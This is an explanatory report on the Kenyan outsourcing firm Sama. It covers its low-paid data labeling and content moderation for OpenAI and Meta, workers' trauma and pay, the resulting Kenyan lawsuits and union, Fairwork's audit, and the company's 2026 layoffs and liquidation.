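OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers labeled material in teams that covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labelers on a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. Without the bonus, a junior labeler's salary was below Sama's own living wage.

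OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. It said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. Without a breakdown of Sama's costs, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap was profit.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental distress. They found the counseling unhelpful and hard to fit around their targets. Three said they had to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Sama also denied limiting anyone to group counseling. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

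Sama ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. In February it had begun a pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and had delivered 1,400, some in categories that are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama said that OpenAI added those categories after the work began, that its East African staff objected, and that it canceled everything. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted illegal images and had not opened the ones in question.

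Four employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, the TIME article about Facebook moderators. Three days after that article came out, Gonzalez told senior executives that the OpenAI work would end. Both reasons may have mattered, since the pilot and the article fell in the same month.

Some labelers did not want the work to stop. One recalled that when managers told them the company wanted to spare them such content, they answered that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

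### The exit of January 2023

On January 10, 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work by March and lay off about 3% of its staff, or roughly 200 people. *Meta Is Being Sued in Kenya, Again* (Elliott, 2023) gives the number of moderators affected as 260. Sama attributed the decision to the "current economic climate" and said it would focus on computer vision, the labeling of images and video. It promised severance packages and 12 months of well-being support, and encouraged the workers to apply for its other vacancies in Kenya and Uganda. Some workers from abroad risked losing their right to remain in Kenya.

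The economy can't have been the whole reason. Moderation had never made up more than 4% of the business, and Sama told Perrigo that it had spent the past year helping clients move the work elsewhere, so it must have started to withdraw in early 2022, around the time of the TIME article and the end of the OpenAI contracts. Gonzalez's interview with the BBC fits this timing better. She said that in hindsight she would not have taken the Facebook contract, because it took energy away from the core business. She had accepted it because she thought moderation was necessary and that Africans should moderate African content.

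Critics thought Meta had decided to end Sama's moderation work. Cori Crider, Foxglove's director, accused Meta of dropping Sama while moderators were organizing and hiding behind another contractor. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) also wrote that Meta canceled the deal after its Kenyan operation led to lawsuits. Meta called it "Sama's decision" in the BBC's *Meta denies African content-moderator firm exit poses risk*, and Sama says the same. The year of preparation supports the companies' version but does not rule out pressure from Meta.

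Majorel, an outsourcing firm from Luxembourg, took over the moderation contract. Crider said workers had reported that base pay there was about half of Sama's. A former Sama moderator told Elliott that he and many colleagues had applied to Majorel and that none of them got a job. Crider told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that Meta should employ all 260 moderators itself, with better pay and full clinical support.

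By leaving content moderation, Sama conceded that some digital work does not belong in a program against poverty, however much it pays. Janah had focused on whether people had work and what they earned, and said little about what the work might do to them. Sama now has a policy against moderating harmful content, which Gonzalez said also rules out projects like OpenAI's. It also has an internal "Ethics Guild" that can refuse contracts. But Gonzalez's regret was about the distraction. Citing the lawsuits, she declined to say whether she believed the employees who said the work had harmed them. Sama still maintains that it paid and recruited them fairly.

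The exit from moderation did not change conditions for the labelers, whose problems with contracts and unpaid time were unrelated to disturbing content. Muldoon and colleagues visited three of Sama's delivery centers in April and May 2023, just after moderation ended. Managers told them that most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers they interviewed had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. Between projects, people waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Workers who missed their targets reported staying late or coming in on Saturdays unpaid. After the researchers presented their findings, Sama extended its standard contract to 12 months, raised base pay to its living wage and took steps to end unpaid overtime.

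Sama also continued to depend on Meta. After January 2023, about 1,500 of its staff still labeled data for Meta, which was at least a fifth of Sama's workforce if 200 people were 3% of it. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Kenya after Meta ended a large contract (Nzomo, 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*).

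## The union, the courts and Sama's labeling work, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, four months after Sama announced its exit from moderation, more than 150 people in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They worked for outsourcing firms that handled content for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the union as the first for content moderators in Africa and reports that the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported the workers.

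Motaung's Alliance had drawn its members from a single employer. A union that covers several contractors can survive when a client moves its work from one firm to another, as Meta had just done. The members wanted better pay and conditions across the industry. These aims are separate from the compensation claims that individual moderators had taken to court, and the vote is not evidence of whether Sama harmed or punished any of them.

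The vote also did not give the union legal power. A Kenyan union must register before it can bargain, and an employer must recognize it only if it represents a majority of the eligible staff. It is unclear whether the African Content Moderators Union has met either condition, or how active it was by late 2026. Short contracts make organizing harder, because a company that hires by the month can let an organizer's contract lapse without dismissing anyone. Muldoon and colleagues interviewed former Sama workers whose contracts had lapsed during attempts to form a union, but their study does not establish that organizing was the reason.

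### Two cases in the labor court

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in May 2022. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Motaung alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. A month later, lawyers for both companies asked for an order to stop him from talking to the press, saying that his doing so could prejudice the case. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him.

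Meta argued that the court had no authority over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove the company from the case, partly because it earns advertising revenue in Kenya. Meta challenged the ruling, and the two sides spent most of a year on procedure. In January 2024, 20 months after the case began, Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve the court papers on Meta abroad.

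In March 2023, 43 of the dismissed moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to more than 180. Sama had made them redundant, which in Kenyan law means dismissing people because their jobs no longer exist, and requires notice and a genuine reason. The moderators said the reason was not genuine, since Majorel was taking over the same work, and that the companies were punishing them for organizing. They must have meant organizing before the May 2023 vote, since Sama had already announced the redundancies by then.

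They also said Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Foxglove's *The Facebook-Sama layoffs* (2023) quotes a recruiter's message telling an applicant that candidates from Sama were "a strict no". If the message is genuine, it is good evidence that Majorel rejected Sama candidates as a group, but it does not show who gave the instruction or why. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Sama had attributed the layoffs to the economic climate.

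The moderators won several early orders. On March 21, 2023, a judge suspended the layoffs and the switch to Majorel. In April the court decided it could hear the case against Meta and kept the suspension in place. In June Justice Byram Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. The court treated Meta as the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Facebook's own software. This finding is the most damaging to Meta so far, but the judge made it at an interim stage, when the aim is to protect people until a trial.

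In August 2023 the parties agreed to 21 days of confidential mediation, with Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, as the planned mediator. Obulutsa, Ross and Potter (2023) reported in *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* that the talks had collapsed by mid-October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of "buying time" by asking for extensions and then refusing to accept responsibility. Outsiders cannot check this because the talks were confidential. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, and the court refused in December. Contempt generally requires deliberate disobedience, so the refusal does not mean Meta had complied with the orders.

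In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases, so both could go to trial. All these rulings concern whether Kenyan courts can hear the claims and what the companies must do in the meantime. No judge has yet decided whether anyone trafficked Motaung, whether Sama's redundancies were a cover for retaliation, or whether Meta had the moderators blacklisted.

### The Ethiopian case and the $1.6 billion claim

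Press reports often confuse the two labor cases with a third case, about Facebook's users. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, accuse Meta of amplifying hateful posts during the war in Tigray. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first post inciting people against him. Nothias's headings use Motaung's case name for the dismissed moderators' case and *Arendse & 182 others* for the Ethiopian case, but the court citations in the notes show that *Arendse* is the dismissed moderators' case.

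| | Motaung | Dismissed moderators | Ethiopian petitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 2022 | March 2023 | December 2022 |
| Court | Employment and Labour Relations Court | Employment and Labour Relations Court | High Court |
| Main claim | Trafficking, poor conditions and union busting | Unlawful redundancy and blacklisting | Amplifying and failing to remove hateful posts |
| Decided so far | Kenyan courts can hear it | Kenyan courts can hear it; interim orders on jobs, pay and care | Kenyan courts can hear it |

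The best-known sum in these disputes, $1.6 billion, probably comes from the Ethiopian case. Nothias describes it as a restitution fund that the petitioners want for victims of hateful content. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* and HapaKenya (2026) attribute the claim to the moderators.

In the Ethiopian case, the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the petition because Facebook still had a content review center in Nairobi, Sama's moderation office, when the petitioners filed it. Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the next hearing, on November 12, 2026, was to deal with Meta's objections to new evidence.

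Another claim against Meta and Sama emerged in August 2026. Thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, identified in the court papers only as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. Split evenly, the claim comes to 120 million shillings each, or about 250 years of a Kenyan moderator's pay before the 2022 raise. Lost wages can explain only a small part of that, so most of it must be for the harm the moderators say they suffered.

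### What Fairwork found among the labelers

The lawsuits concern work that Sama had given up. Muldoon and colleagues studied the labeling work it kept, in a project for Fairwork, which scores companies on how they treat their workers. Sama volunteered for the study. The researchers held 46 interviews with workers and managers at two centers in Nairobi and one in Gulu. Sama arranged most of the interviews and provided its own meeting rooms for them, and some workers said managers had personally invited them. These arrangements should have favored the company, which makes the workers' complaints more credible.

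The researchers also spoke to current and former employees they had found without Sama's help, including dismissed moderators, who had reason to be critical. Neither group can show how common a problem was in a workforce of 2,000 to 4,000.

The evidence on pay is the strongest, because the researchers checked payslips. One labeler in Kenya had a base salary of 23,805 shillings a month, 13% below the living wage Sama had calculated. Another said newcomers started on 20,000. In Uganda, every base salary reported by the lowest-paid workers was below Sama's figure. A senior employee said the company liked to use its flexibility "to maybe pay a little bit below". Some workers had taken out high-interest loans to get through the month.

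Labelers worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. with an hour for all breaks, including trips to the toilet. Software recorded whether they were working, idle or looking at another website. Their contracts lasted only a few months, and most feared going "on the bench" without pay. Managers estimated that at any time Sama had about 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had finished its training course and 1,000 on the bench. Janah's offer was so valuable because jobs were scarce, but that scarcity also made it risky for workers to complain.

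The most serious reports concerned women. Workers at more than one center said male managers had demanded sex or a relationship in return for a job or job security. One said this was so common that it no longer made news. Workers also said that managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying three months of leave, and one knew of five to seven cases. The interviewees were anonymous and no court has tested their accounts, but similar accounts from different centers are hard to dismiss as one person's grudge.

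Almost everyone interviewed for the study in Gulu had a bachelor's degree, and a supervisor there said the company now hired only graduates as labelers. A manager said graduates learned the work faster. Hiring only graduates goes against the purpose of impact sourcing if it shuts out people with less schooling, though graduates can also be poor. Sama reported in early 2023 that 70% of its impact hires in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day and that 76% had been unemployed or underemployed.

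Janah's promise that Sama would be a stepping stone to better work looked weaker than it had in the MIT trial. By 2023 managers wanted workers to stay three or four years, rather than the year or so she had described, and many had stayed more than five. Sama had not surveyed its former employees for some time and had placed few people in better-paid jobs elsewhere. Some workers valued the office and communication skills they had learned, but several thought the labeling itself prepared them only for other labeling jobs.

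Many of those interviewed were nonetheless grateful for the work. They had used their wages to pay off debts, continue their education and support parents and siblings. People who had worked for other outsourcing firms in the region rated Sama among the better employers. This suggests that conditions at those firms may be even worse, though the researchers did not study them systematically.

### From zero to five out of ten

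Fairwork scores a company on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. Sama scored 0 out of 10 in August 2023 and 5 in December. In between, it changed its pay, contracts and overtime, removed the screen-monitoring software and began a campaign against sexual harassment. Some of the workers originally interviewed confirmed the changes.

Conditions at Sama improved, but by less than the four-month rise in its Fairwork score suggests. Fairwork gives a point only when it has verifiable evidence that a company meets a standard, so a company can score zero even if some of its conditions are good. New policies can earn points before anyone knows how well they work. A campaign against harassment, for example, may take years to change how managers behave, especially if women still fear losing their jobs.

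Muldoon and colleagues argue that competition limits a labeling company's social impact unless others push back. The improvement supports their point about outside pressure. Sama had advertised a living wage for years without paying it to everyone as a base salary. It began to do so within months of outside researchers presenting their findings, while the press and the courts were also examining its conduct.

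The researchers' argument about competition is weaker. If competition had left no room for better terms, Sama could not have improved them so quickly. The researchers partly accept this. Managers told them that two of Sama's funders, a pension fund and a development fund, would tolerate lower margins and slower returns than ordinary venture investors. This is better evidence of the funders' patience than their own announcements, though it still comes from the company. Managers had more room to improve conditions than their earlier practice suggested, but they used it only under outside pressure.

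Clients could apply that pressure more regularly. Some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them. Since January 2023, German law has required companies to watch for human rights abuses in their supply chains, with fines of up to €8 million. Kenya has less reason to be strict with foreign clients because it wants the jobs. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government has in effect taken Meta's side.

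### The glasses and the end of the Meta contract

On February 27, 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were labeling private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). The labels were meant to help Meta's AI learn to interpret what the glasses recorded. Workers described seeing people undress, have sex, use the toilet and handle bank details. Sama had left moderation to concentrate on labeling images and video, but this work shows that labeling can also expose people to material they would rather not see.

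Kenya's data protection office confirmed on March 31 that it was investigating the glasses. On April 16 Sama announced that it would make 1,108 people in Nairobi redundant and that Meta had ended a "major engagement". Nzomo says the contract covered moderation as well as labeling. That is probably a mistake, since Sama had stopped moderating three years earlier, and WHIO, an American broadcaster, describes Sama's remaining work for Meta as services such as data labeling.

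Meta ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish report, so a link with the glasses is plausible. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* quotes Meta as saying that Sama "don't meet our standards". Sama disputed that. Its country head, Annepeace Alwala, said only that client programs change, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Neither company has confirmed that Meta left because workers had talked about the footage, and HapaKenya treats a connection with the privacy investigations as speculation. Meta could have been unhappy about the leak, Sama's handling of the footage or something unrelated.

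The redundancies show how much Sama depended on one client. If Sama still employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa, the 1,108 redundancies were between 28% and 55% of that workforce. Not all of those laid off had worked on the Meta contract, so its loss also put other employees out of work. Sama said that "a significant number" had worked on it, according to TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*. Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. A 12-month contract gives a labeler more security than a one-month contract, but not for long once the client has left.

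HapaKenya (2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that monitors technology companies in Africa, compared relying on outsourcing to "building a house on sand". The comparison fits Sama's position in 2026, though outsourcing is only part of the reason. A supplier with many clients of similar size could have lost one and moved most of the affected staff to other projects. Sama could do this only to a limited extent, and its largest known client was also its co-defendant in court.

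On November 9, 2026, TIME reported that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. In a letter to its creditors, the company blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Legal costs may well have contributed, but losing the Meta contract probably did too, because Sama had been fighting lawsuits since 2022 and had lost the contract only seven months earlier.

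The liquidation could make Sama's former workers less likely to collect any compensation they win. They are suing Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ. If it closes along with the rest of Sama, they may have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets. The rulings that let them sue Meta have therefore become more important. Eight days after TIME's report, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described a new call by the Oversight Lab for compensation, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. The group complains that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the client that benefits from their work remains out of reach.
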